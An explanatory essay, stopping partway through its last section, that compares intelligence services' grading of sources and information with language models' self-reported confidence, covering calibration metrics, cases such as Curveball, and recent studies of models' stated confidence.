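# Stated Confidence and Assigned Grades: Who Should Rate an AI System's Reports

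## The two-part intelligence grade and a model's stated confidence

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give a number for how likely an answer is to be correct. Intelligence services also rate the reports they receive, but an officer sets the rating without input from the person who supplied the report. Both ratings are for a reader who must decide how much to rely on a claim without being able to check it directly.

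Suppose a user asks a model who received the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize for biologically inspired computing. The model answers "Geoffrey Hinton" and adds "95% sure". An intelligence officer then receives this reply and has to write a grade beside it. What grade would she write?

In her terms, the model is the *source*, which is the person, device or AI system whose report she is grading. The *collector* is the officer who obtains the report from the source and passes it on, and the *analyst* is the person who weighs it against other information. The 95% is the model's *stated confidence*, meaning the probability or verbal rating that a model gives, when asked, that its own answer is correct. An *assigned grade* is a rating of the same answer by someone or something other than the model that produced it.

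### The letter and the number

The U.S. Army field manual *Human Intelligence Collector Operations* (FM 2-22.3, 2006) lists the two scales in Appendix B. The officer picks a letter for the source and a number for the item of information, so a complete grade looks like B2 or F6.

| Letter | Label | Doubt about the source's authenticity, trustworthiness or competence | Past reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
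| A | Reliable | None | Completely reliable |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor | Valid most of the time |
| C | Fairly reliable | Some | Has included valid information |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant | Has included valid information |
| E | Unreliable | The source lacks all three | Invalid |
| F | Cannot be judged | No basis for a view | No basis for a view |

| Number | Label | Confirmed by other independent sources? | Logical in itself? | Fit with other information |
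|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed | Yes | Yes | Consistent |
| 2 | Probably true | No | Yes | Consistent |
| 3 | Possibly true | No | Reasonably | Agrees with some of it |
| 4 | Doubtfully true | No | No, but possible | No other information exists |
| 5 | Improbable | No | No | Contradicted |
| 6 | Cannot be judged | No basis for a view | No basis for a view | No basis for a view |

The Army bases the letter "in every instance" on the source's previous reporting. A source with no previous reporting gets an F, however expert or sincere he seems. The F means that the officer has no record to go on, not that she distrusts him. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024), a formal study of how officers use the scales, also gives F to a source who has reported before but never delivered anything relevant. This second case matters for AI systems because a model may have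 answered thousands of programming questions for an office and still have no record there on the history of engineering prizes.

Similarly, officers generally give a 6 on the number scale when a report is so new that they have nothing to compare it with. A 6 does not mark the information as false, as a 5 does.

So the officer with the Rosenblatt answer writes F, assuming that she has never used this model for this kind of question. The number depends on what else she has. Hinton is a famous researcher on neural networks and the prize bears the name of a pioneer of neural networks, so the answer is logical and fits what she knows, which would make it a 2. If she knows nothing about the field, it is a 6. And if she looks up the list of winners, she will find that the 2010 award went to Michio Sugeno, and the grade drops to 5. (The fit is imperfect, since the row for 5 also describes information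 that is illogical in itself, but it is the only row for a report that other information contradicts.)

None of these grades would change if the model had written "60% sure" or "99.9% sure", because the source's own confidence is not a criterion on either scale. The letter depends on the source's record and on doubts about authenticity, trustworthiness and competence. The number depends on confirmation, internal logic and fit with other information. An informant who swears to his story gets the same grade as one who says "I think so" if their records are equally good and their stories are equally well supported.

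The 95% also cannot help the answer earn a 1, because that grade requires confirmation by other independent sources and the 95% comes from the same model as the answer. Asking the same model again does not provide independent confirmation either.

A source's certainty can carry real information when there is a record of how often the source has been right when certain. If an informant has said "I'm certain" fifty times and been right forty-nine times, an officer would be foolish to ignore the fifty-first, but only because of that record, which the officer kept, not the informant. Likewise, whether a model's stated 95% deserves any weight depends on how often the model was right when it gave that number before.

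### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and the share of answers that prove correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives at 0.7 are right. *Discrimination* is the extent to which a model tends to give correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. A reader deciding which answers to check needs discrimination, which calibration alone does not guarantee.

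If a model gives ten answers, each with a stated confidence of 0.9, and seven are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. It also shows no discrimination, because its stated confidence is the same for the three wrong answers as for the seven right ones.

Researchers usually report three measures:

- *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence, with each band weighted by the number of answers in it. With $n_b$ of the $N$ answers in band $b$, $\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)|$, and 0 is perfect.
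- *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, with a tie counting as half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and lower is better.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain AUROC as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is how often the bet wins. In the example, all 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. The ECE is 0.20, because all ten answers fall into one band with a gap of 0.20. The Brier score is (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.25, the same as for a model that gave 0.5 confidence every time.

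Now keep the ten answers as they are and change only the numbers attached to them.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all ten | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 on all ten | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 on the seven right answers, 0.6 on the three wrong ones | 0.25 | 1 | 0.115 |

Stating 0.7 for every answer gives a perfect ECE but doesn't help the reader judge any single answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always has zero ECE. The bottom row has the worst ECE in the table, but a user should prefer its numbers because checking every answer marked 0.6 will catch all three errors. This is why *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after a model reasons, reports all three measures together.

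Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on where the researcher draws the bands. With ten equal bands, the ten answers in the bottom row have an ECE of 0.25. If everything from 0.5 upwards goes into a single band, the same answers have an ECE of 0.11, the difference between their mean confidence of 0.81 and their accuracy of 0.70.

The Brier score needs no bands. It is also a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability he believes. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. Only the first term depends on $p$, and it is zero when $p = q$. For $q = 0.7$, the expected score is 0.21 at a stated 0.7 and 0.25 at a stated 0.9, as in the table. But the score combines calibration, discrimination and the difficulty of the questions in one number, so a poor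 Brier score does not by itself show what went wrong.

### Stated confidence in recent tests

The "95% sure" of the opening case is a very common reply. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 gave exactly 95 on 42.1% of its answers and Qwen3-235B did so on 51.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68.4%. The six models tested could choose any whole number from 0 to 100, but each used only 15 to 28 of them. AUROC stayed fairly high, so stated confidence was still somewhat useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. But a 95 is weaker evidence than it sounds when the model gives that number almost half the time.

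Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found a result close to the ten-answer example. Six models each answered 41 questions three times from a folder of invented financial documents. When the folder held only the documents that contained the answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated confidence between 90 and 100 for all 123 of its answers, with a mean of 98.5, and 82.9% were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used a wider range. It put 97 answers in the top band, with a mean of 94.5, and 94.8% of those were right. Another 20 fell between 80 and 89, and only 65% of those were right. ECE calculated from the published bands is about 0.16 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.05 for Fable 5. A reader could have used Fable 5's ratings to decide which answers to check, though the top band still held five errors.

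The test is small, and the program that marked the answers was sometimes too strict. For example, it could reject "$8.4M" when the expected answer was "$8.4 million". When Sánchez added such equivalences, 46 verdicts across all the models and conditions changed from wrong to right, so these figures probably overstate the overconfidence somewhat.

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well calibrated its stated confidence is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 unpublished four-option questions, some of them deliberately unanswerable without having been at a particular place on a particular day. Someone who guessed at random and stated 25% confidence each time would expect a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, and five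 of the fifteen models scored worse than the random guesser would have. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right, against 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models. The volunteer made more mistakes but stated lower confidence in them. One volunteer is a weak human baseline, but the result shows that a less accurate respondent can be about as well calibrated as a more accurate one.

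Discrimination varies widely with the task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a test in which six models had to pick out the answer by a teenage author. DeepSeek V4 stated an average confidence of 88.0 with a standard deviation of only 5.2 points, which left almost no room to separate good answers from bad. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly *more* confident when it was wrong (a correlation of −0.143 between confidence and correctness), and Claude Fable 5 was slightly less confident when it was wrong (+0.119). Guessing an author's age is an odd task, and a model may have little to go on. *EarthRecord* (2026) reports much better results on questions about land change in satellite images, with an AUROC of 0.78 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 0.79 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.85 for GPT-6.1 Terra, though only 0.67 for the older Gemini 3 Flash.

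Some models also overstate their confidence on the same questions where others understate it. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), models had to name the person who wrote a given text. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated an average confidence of 43% but was right 5% of the time, whereas the Claude models were right more often than their stated confidence implied. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with a stated confidence of 80% or more in 0.3% of its answers, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

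A stated confidence therefore means little unless the reader knows which model gave it and how that model has done on similar questions. The clearest case is the satellite test, where GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Astra's mean confidence was 0.87 on right answers and 0.78 on wrong ones, while Opus's was 0.72 and 0.57. A stated confidence of 0.75 was thus above Opus's average for right answers but below Astra's average for wrong ones.

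## Deciding who assigns the grade: source, collector or analyst

At least two people, the collector and the analyst, usually judge an intelligence report before it reaches a policymaker. Each knows things the other doesn't, and intelligence officers have disagreed about how much of the judging each should do.

### Appraisals and Evaluations

Pechan's *The Collector's Role in Evaluation* describes how American intelligence divided the work when he wrote it, some time after the Hungarian uprising of 1956, which he discusses. The CIA released the article in 1994. Some evidence about whether a report is true lies outside the report: how reliable the source is, what he has access to, and how he got this particular item. The rest lies in the content, which may or may not agree with other information and make sense in light of it. The collector supplied the outside evidence by rating the source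 and describing how the source got the information. The analyst considered both kinds of evidence and judged the content.

A collector could give his own view of whether the report was true, but he had to call it an "appraisal". His view of why the report mattered went under "comments". Only analysts did "evaluation", and clandestine reports carried a warning that the information was unevaluated, even when the collector had tested it thoroughly.

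Pechan calls this division a fiction, mainly because a collector cannot do even his official share of the grading without judging the content. A source graded C has to report well for a considerable period to earn a B, and he keeps the B until he has done worse for another considerable period. But a B source may know little about a new subject, lose his access, or have a reason to slant a particular story, and the collector will notice only if he studies what the source reports. Pechan gives a staunch anti-Communist in Japan who reports on the movements of Communist organizers as an easy case, and a Japanese socialist reporting on Japanese politics as a hard one.

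The account of how the source got the information raises the same problem. If a conspirator describes his own plot, his reliability helps show whether the report is true, but if he passes on what a friend told him, it helps show only whether the friend said it. The collector then has to work back from the content to find out who knew what, and he needs to understand the subject to ask the right questions.

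Collectors also make some judgments that nobody can reverse. A collector may discard a report as irrelevant, and analysts then cannot evaluate it because they never receive it.

Pechan thinks it is often impractical for the collector to write down all his evidence and leave the verdict to the analyst, because the details are too many or too elusive to put in a report and mean more to someone who lives in the place. In his view, American estimates missed the Hungarian uprising primarily because there were no qualified observers on the spot, even though the analysts were excellent. He also quotes a review in which analysts asked for more interpretation from the field during a crisis.

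He concedes that collectors may identify with their sources and want their operations to succeed. He answers that experienced collectors learn to undersell, since overselling makes them look bad later, but he gives no evidence for this. His stronger answer is that analysts have biases too. He cites Pearl Harbor as a reminder that they may play down evidence that conflicts with what they already believe.

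Pechan treats a collector's judgment as tentative until an analyst has reviewed and confirmed it, because the analyst may have reports the collector has never seen and has more time to think. If the two disagree, he wants the analyst to examine and document the disagreement and, in important cases, refer it back to the collector. Pechan never considers letting the source grade himself.

### "I saw it" and "I am certain"

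The source still has some influence on the grade under British police rules. In the *Intelligence report* guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, the person who submits a report grades the source as reliable, untested or not reliable. "Reliable" requires both competence and a record of generally reliable information. The same form also uses a letter from A to E to describe the information, whereas the Army's letter describes the source. The police letter depends largely on how the source came to know the information.

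Imagine an informant who tells an officer where to find a stolen van:

| What the officer has | Letter | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The informant saw the van in a yard this morning | A | Known directly to the source |
| The informant's brother told him about it, and an unconnected witness also saw the van there | B | Known indirectly, but corroborated |
| The informant's brother told him about it, and there is nothing else | C | Known indirectly |
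| An anonymous note names the yard | D | Not known: no means of assessing the information |
| The informant saw the van this morning, but police have had it in a pound since yesterday | E | Suspected to be false |

The officer's main evidence for choosing between A and C will often be the informant's *account of access*, meaning a description of how the source was in a position to know. This account can change the letter from C to A. The scheme has no place for a *claim of confidence*, such as "I am certain the van is there", so adding "I am certain" to any row of the table would not change the letter.

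The College does not explain the difference, but a natural explanation is that an account of access contains facts someone else can check. The officer can ask where the informant was standing and whether the gate was open, and he may be able to find out whether the informant was in town that morning. If the informant says only that he is certain, the officer has little to ask about, and few informants have reported often enough for him to know how often they are right when they say they are certain.

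A source's confidence also can't make up for poor access to the information. *From Unreliable Sources*, a philosophical paper on how intelligence services learn from human sources, treats reliability as the share of the original information that survives each retelling. If a source hears a story from a friend with reliability 0.5 and passes it on with reliability 0.9, the resulting report has reliability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Even if he is entirely sure of the story and repeats it carefully, he can't make it more reliable than it was when he heard it.

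Some approaches do take the source's confidence into account. The same paper quotes a checklist of sixteen questions for evaluators by the researchers Irwin and Mandel. One question is how confident the source is in the information, and the next is whether he has access to it. The evaluator treats the source's answer as one piece of evidence among many and still sets the grade.

The distinction also applies to AI systems. The "95% sure" that came with the Hinton answer is a claim of confidence. If the model had written "I found this on the official list of winners", that would have been an account of access, and the user could have opened the list and seen Michio Sugeno's name. The account might be false, since models sometimes cite pages that do not support the answer, but a user who discovers this learns something about the model. A single wrong answer at 95% shows very little, because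 even a perfectly calibrated model gets one in twenty of those wrong.

### When the officer is the source

Now suppose the officer sees the van himself while on patrol and submits a report. The College of Policing accepts that officers and staff can be sources, and it doesn't exempt them from the rule that the submitter does the grading, so he grades himself as a source.

The form works badly when the source is also the person receiving the information. A source counts as "untested" if they have not previously given information to the recipient, which has no clear meaning in this case. They are also unlikely to mark themselves "not reliable", a grade that covers doubts about a source's motive or trustworthiness.

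The force's intelligence unit later reviews the report's provenance and can contact the officer who submitted it, whose name and station are on the form. However, the unit treats the officer's grading as credible unless there is an obvious discrepancy. The officers who eventually act on the report see only the final version, which hides the identity of every source, including police officers. Its text must not hint at how close the source was to the events, so they cannot tell that the source graded himself.

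So doctrine sometimes lets the source assign the grade. Self-grading is presumably tolerable here because the force has trained the officer, knows where he was on shift and can discipline him if he lies. He also bases the letter on access, writing A because he saw the van, regardless of how sure he feels. A model that attaches "95% sure" to its own answer is grading itself too, but the user often has no comparable record of the model and no account of its access to check.

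### Reasons for keeping the grade from the source

Neither the grading appendix of the U.S. Army manual nor the police guidance explains why an ordinary source should not grade himself. The likely reasons must be inferred from what these and other documents tell graders to watch for.

One reason not to let sources grade themselves is that they have an interest in being believed. The police guidance lists motive among the grounds for marking a source "not reliable", and Pechan tells collectors to keep analyzing their sources' motives. *From Unreliable Sources* adds that people on the losing side of a civil war tend to assure foreign powers that the enemy is weak, whether or not they know anything about it. The rest of the argument is inference. A source who would lie about an event would presumably also lie about his own reliability. Fabricators would give themselves the top grade, as would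 many honest sources, so the grade would no longer distinguish between them.

Sources also cannot see the other reporting. Pechan notes that collectors never know what else the analyst has, and it is safe to infer that most sources see even less. *From Unreliable Sources* gives an example of how much this can matter. A collector asks a source for a seven-digit code, and the source, who cannot remember it, blurts out a number and warns that it could be anything. A second, unconnected source does the same and gives the same number. If both were guessing at random, the chance of a match would be one in ten million. Neither source believed his own answer, but the collector has good reason to believe the code once he has ruled out other explanations, such as a familiar taxi number. He can conclude this only because he has both reports.

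The lack of a common scale has the least support in the documents. The College of Policing wants standard reports so that different agencies can have shared confidence in them, and *From Unreliable Sources* reports a complaint that even professionals interpret "usually reliable" in widely different ways. Neither document discusses self-grading, but untrained informants are unlikely to use the labels more consistently than officers do. Language models also lack a common scale. In the satellite-image test described earlier, a stated 0.75 was high for one model and low for another.

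Like a human source who hasn't seen the other reporting, a model asked a question in isolation hasn't seen the user's other documents. An asylum applicant has an interest in being believed, but whether a model has anything like a motive to sound sure depends on how its developers trained it.

Pechan's argument also counts against ignoring the source's confidence altogether. He objects to silencing the collector because the collector knows things that he cannot fully write down, but the source was even closer to the events. An informant's hesitation may reflect small details that he could not list, and a collector who records only the informant's account of his access will lose them. Researchers have tested whether models likewise have some information about their own errors that outsiders cannot recover. If they do, discarding their stated confidence loses that information. Pechan's remedy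 for collectors would also work here. The report would include the source's opinion, labeled as the source's own, and someone with a wider view would decide what it is worth.

### Curveball and the analysts who could not meet him

A grade can still be inaccurate when someone other than the source assigns it. The best-known failure involved "Curveball", an Iraqi defector in Germany who described mobile factories for biological weapons. German intelligence questioned him and, from early 2000, passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the human-intelligence arm of the US Defense Intelligence Agency. About 100 reports followed, but the Germans refused to give the Americans direct access to him.

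Defense HUMINT made no attempt to check Curveball. Its officials regarded the service as a "conduit" and held that validating a source was entirely the analysts' job. Pechan had warned about this division of labor, and here it went further than the official rules of his day, which at least had the collector rate the source. The analysts could judge whether Curveball's story was consistent and technically plausible, but they could not establish from their desks whether he had been where he claimed.

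CIA weapons analysts found the story convincing, largely because it was so detailed. *From Unreliable Sources* argues that detail from a single uncorroborated source should instead lower confidence in the story, since a detailed story needs more things to be true at once and is therefore less probable in advance than a vague one. Detail becomes strong evidence only when a second, independent source gives the same details.

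There was also evidence against Curveball. By 2001, satellite images showed a wall across the path his trailers supposedly used. Analysts dismissed this, speculating that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive them. In December 2002 a CIA operations officer argued at a meeting that nobody had properly vetted him, and that his reporting had become less helpful once he had secured the right to stay in Germany. A weapons analyst defended him, and the analyst's view prevailed. The operations officer later recalled that the head of CIA operations told her she was not qualified to judge Curveball and should leave it to the analysts. He did not remember the meeting but said he would have agreed that the decision was the analysts' to make.

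The October 2002 national estimate on Iraq's weapons called Curveball a defector the intelligence community deemed "credible". Apparently this meant only that his reports were technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would take it as a judgment of the man. Under the Army's scales, the man and his reports would have been rated separately. Secretary of State Colin Powell used the reporting at the United Nations in February 2003. When the CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. Travel records had already shown that he was outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have been at a production site during a fatal accident. The CIA concluded that he had made up his reports, probably to gain asylum.

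His account of how he knew what he reported may also have been garbled on its way to Washington. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, five senior German intelligence officials said they had warned the Americans that he never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them. On the police scale, that would suggest a C for the production claims rather than an A. The officials had their own reputations to protect, and their version is hard to reconcile with his story about the accident. Still, a separate entry for how he knew each thing would have made the discrepancy easier to spot.

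In a related case, the grade was right but was recorded separately from the report. Another defector, supplied by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had also described mobile laboratories. In May 2002 Defense HUMINT issued a notice that he was a fabricator but did not recall his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognize the report as his. They began using the report again in July, and it appeared in both the October estimate and Powell's speech.

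### Reviewers who never disagreed

FBI agents recruit, vet and run their own informants, so the collector, called a handler when the source is a person, does much of the grading. Handlers can become too close to their informants. One FBI handler tipped off the gangster James "Whitey" Bulger, a long-term informant, who then fled prosecution. To guard against this, a unit at FBI headquarters reviews informants independently of their handlers.

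The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management* (2019) found that this review had lost much of its independence. Under a process that the FBI adopted nationwide in 2018, each field office chose which of its informants headquarters would examine. Headquarters wrote a report, a panel at the field office decided whether to keep the informant, and headquarters then agreed or disagreed. The auditors counted 718 panels between March 2017 and September 2018, a period that included a pilot phase. The field offices dropped 39 informants and kept 679, and headquarters agreed with every decision to keep one.

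Perfect agreement could mean that the field offices had decided well, or that they were holding back troublesome informants, as several FBI officials told the auditors they might be. One official described the cases the offices sent as possible "softballs". The auditors did not test this, but they found that headquarters had no process for checking the selection, and that the unit's former chief saw its job as supporting the field offices rather than overseeing them. The number of people on this work at headquarters also fell from 213 in February 2010 to 29 in March 2019.

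By contrast, a joint committee of the FBI and the Justice Department reviewed informants who had served for more than five years. Between February 2016 and November 2018, it closed the informant's file or attached conditions, questions or recommendations in 33% of 414 decisions. Reviewers with some distance from the handlers thus often found something to change. The figures do not measure how many bad cases headquarters missed, because the two sets of informants were different.

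The headquarters analysts were also told to state facts in their reports and leave out conclusions and recommendations. One said he could suggest a polygraph test to a handler by telephone but could not put the suggestion in the informant's file. Officials told the auditors that field offices did not want negative material on file, because defense lawyers might obtain it and prosecutors might then refuse to use the informant as a witness. A handler who later took over the informant would therefore not find the analyst's doubts in the file.

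## Asking a model for its confidence and scoring the reply

An officer can judge how sure an informant is by asking him, having him repeat his story a week later, or watching his face while he talks. Researchers can do roughly the same with a language model. They call every resulting number "confidence", although the numbers measure different things and often differ for the same answer.

### Four ways of getting a number

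Suppose a researcher wants a confidence score for the answer "Geoffrey Hinton" to the question about the Rosenblatt award. She has four common options:

- *Direct confidence.* The prompt asks for an answer and a probability together, and the model writes both in one reply. The "95% sure" in the opening example is of this kind.
- *Second-call rating*, usually called P(True). In a new request, the researcher shows the model the question and the answer "Geoffrey Hinton" and asks how likely it is that this answer is true.
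- *Token-probability confidence.* A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The researcher looks up the probabilities of the tokens in the answer and combines them. If the model gave 0.80 to "Geoffrey" and then 0.98 to "Hinton", their geometric mean is √(0.80 × 0.98) ≈ 0.89. Using this mean keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long.
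- *Agreement.* The researcher asks the same question several more times, with some randomness in the replies, and counts how often the same answer comes back. If two of three further replies name Hinton, the score is 0.67.

Direct confidence and second-call ratings are self-reports. Token-probability confidence and agreement are measurements that the researcher makes on the model without prompting it to rate its confidence. P(True) can be either. It is a measurement when researchers use the probability the model gave to the word "True" rather than its written reply. But the measurements are no more independent than the self-reports, since all four numbers come from the same model as the answer.

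Token probabilities have two further problems. They measure how likely the model was to write particular words, so if it might equally have written "Hinton" or "Geoffrey E. Hinton", each wording gets only part of the probability, which understates the model's confidence in the answer. Reasoning inflates them, as Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", it will give C a very high probability, however shaky the reasoning was. The researchers also could not get usable token probabilities from DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's o3, so for some models an outsider can only ask for a confidence number or count how often the model repeats an answer.

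### A test on 100 trivia questions

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared direct confidence, second-call ratings and agreement on 100 short-answer general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. They used DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 without training either model to state confidence better or fitting a correction to the numbers. Each model first gave an answer with its confidence. In a second call, they asked for the probability that that answer was true, and in three more calls they asked the question afresh.

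The researchers dropped a question about the origin of French fries because its reference answer was open to dispute. Of the remaining 99, DeepSeek got 90 right and Sonnet 91.

| Model | Method | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Direct confidence | 0.956 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Second-call rating | 0.920 | 0.132 | 0.133 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Agreement of three samples | 0.765 | 0.057 | 0.064 |
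| Claude Sonnet 5 | Direct confidence | 0.937 | 0.049 | 0.048 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Second-call rating | 0.959 | 0.061 | 0.075 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Agreement of three samples | 0.790 | 0.148 | 0.144 |

Direct confidence was the cheapest method to run and did about as well as any other. DeepSeek's second-call ratings were too low, averaging 0.776 when 91% of the answers were correct, but they still ranked the answers well. Sonnet's second-call ratings ranked its answers slightly better than its direct confidence did.

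Agreement between replies was clearly the worst at ranking. All three further replies repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. One of these errors named the wrong boxer, and another gave the wrong origin for an early ambulance. An officer would expect something like this, because an informant who believes a false story will probably tell it the same way again.

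These unanimous errors limit the AUROC because an error with full agreement can at best tie with a right answer, and a tie counts as half. DeepSeek's maximum is (4 × 0.5 + 5 × 1) / 9 = 0.78, which it would reach if every right answer had full agreement and the other five errors did not. Its observed AUROC was 0.765. Sonnet's maximum is (2 × 0.5 + 6 × 1) / 8 = 0.875, so something else also lowered its score. One possible cause is the program that compared the replies. It had marked "Hazell" wrong where the reference answer was "James Hazell", and it may likewise have counted differently worded replies as disagreement.

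Meyer and colleagues also tried averaging direct confidence with agreement. AUROC rose to 0.973 for DeepSeek and fell to 0.926 for Sonnet, but either change could have been due to chance.

Every figure in the table is uncertain because there were so few errors. Each of DeepSeek's nine errors accounts for a ninth of the AUROC, so one error could change it by up to 0.11. If DeepSeek had given its highest confidence to an error it had rated low, its AUROC could have dropped from 0.956 to about 0.85. The test shows that direct confidence can be very informative on easy questions, but it can't show whether it is better than a second call.

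Marking errors also matter a great deal at this scale. The researchers reread every answer that the program had marked wrong and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. In one case, the reference answer gave Jimmy Connors ten Grand Slam singles titles, and the model had correctly answered eight. Marking right answers wrong exaggerates a model's overconfidence, as in the test on invented financial documents. The researchers did not reread the answers marked right, so any wrong answer that the program had accepted stayed in, which would make the models look better than they were.

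#### Crossing the threshold

Suppose an office has a person check every answer rated below 0.8. Meyer and colleagues tested how stable such a rule would be. They kept the 99 answers fixed and repeated the second call with two other prompts that meant the same thing. One asked for the probability of being right on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other asked for the probability of being *wrong*, which they subtracted from one.

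Ratings moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and four to nine of the 99 answers (4.0% to 9.1%) crossed the 0.8 line, so whether a person would check those answers depended on the wording of the prompt. Some of the changes in Sonnet's ratings may be due to chance, because the researchers could not control the randomness of its replies, and the same prompt might have produced a different number.

Stated confidence was less useful in longer text. DeepSeek wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence for each claim, and Sonnet checked the claims against Wikipedia without seeing the confidence. Of the 88 claims that the articles could settle, 83 were supported, with a mean confidence of 0.919, and five were contradicted, with a mean of 0.830. One of those five had a confidence of at least 0.90. Five errors are very few, but a reader who checked only claims below 0.8 would probably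 have missed some of them. The automatic check was also poor. The researchers reviewed its 20 "contradicted" verdicts and overturned 15.

### Harder questions and smaller models

Stated confidence looks good on the trivia test and bad in other studies. Most of the difference probably comes from how hard the questions are. A model that states 95% for every answer is overconfident by 4 points on a test where it gets 91% right and by 70 points on a test where it gets 25% right.

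Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and published their analysis plan in advance. Across six question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, and on judging whether a supplied answer was made up. All but the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, were underconfident on science trivia and school reading comprehension.

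Psychologists have observed this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. The usual explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder or easier. That makes confidence too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

The six sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, in which only difficulty changes. It gives a model a person's sex and current age and asks it to guess the person's age at death. The model then states how likely its guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. For the one-year range, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the real figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5%, and the real figure was 92.0%. Between those two ranges, the real probability rose by 82 percentage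 points, while stated confidence rose by only 46.

Models that reason before answering did much better on LifeEval. For the five models sold as reasoning models, stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, and the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037. For the other six, the correlation was 0.48 and the average ECE was 0.150. The worst case, Claude Haiku 3, stated an average confidence of 79.8% in guesses that had a 53.0% chance of being right.

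Two of the data-cleaning decisions are somewhat suspect. The researchers kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut the law-school puzzles from 230 to 86. They also discarded 54 replies containing something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because they had no rule for scoring them, though these may have been some of the better-judged replies in the study.

Small models show the largest overconfidence on a hard test. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, their five main models got between 16% and 29% right. Mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than accuracy, or roughly 85% to 98%. It was also 25 to 60 points higher than the models' token-probability confidence on the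 same questions, so the token probabilities gave at least some indication of low accuracy that the stated numbers did not.

On the four easier tests in the same audit, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities and sometimes worse. This again suggests that test difficulty explains much of the result. The effect of model size is harder to isolate. In the LifeEval results, Llama 3.1 70B had a higher ECE than the 8B version (0.185 against 0.142), and the reasoning models differ from the others in both training and scale.

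Difficulty may also affect discrimination, though there is less evidence for this. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better where the model was more accurate, but this rests on six combinations of model and test (rank correlation 0.71, p = 0.11). *Domain-level metacognitive monitoring in frontier LLMs* (2026) is broader, covering 33 models and 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge. Of its six subject areas, applied and professional knowledge had the highest mean AUROC, at 0.742. Formal reasoning and natural science were the hardest areas.

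That is far below the 0.94 to 0.96 on the trivia test. Multiple choice probably explains part of the gap, because a model can guess right with low confidence, which lowers its AUROC. Still, for anyone planning to rely on stated confidence, an AUROC closer to 0.7 than 0.95 is the safer assumption until tests on their own questions show otherwise.

### Changes in the prompt

Researchers have long disagreed about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are the better guide. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that which is better can depend on the text that came before the answer when the researcher looked up its token probabilities. Some papers don't report this text.

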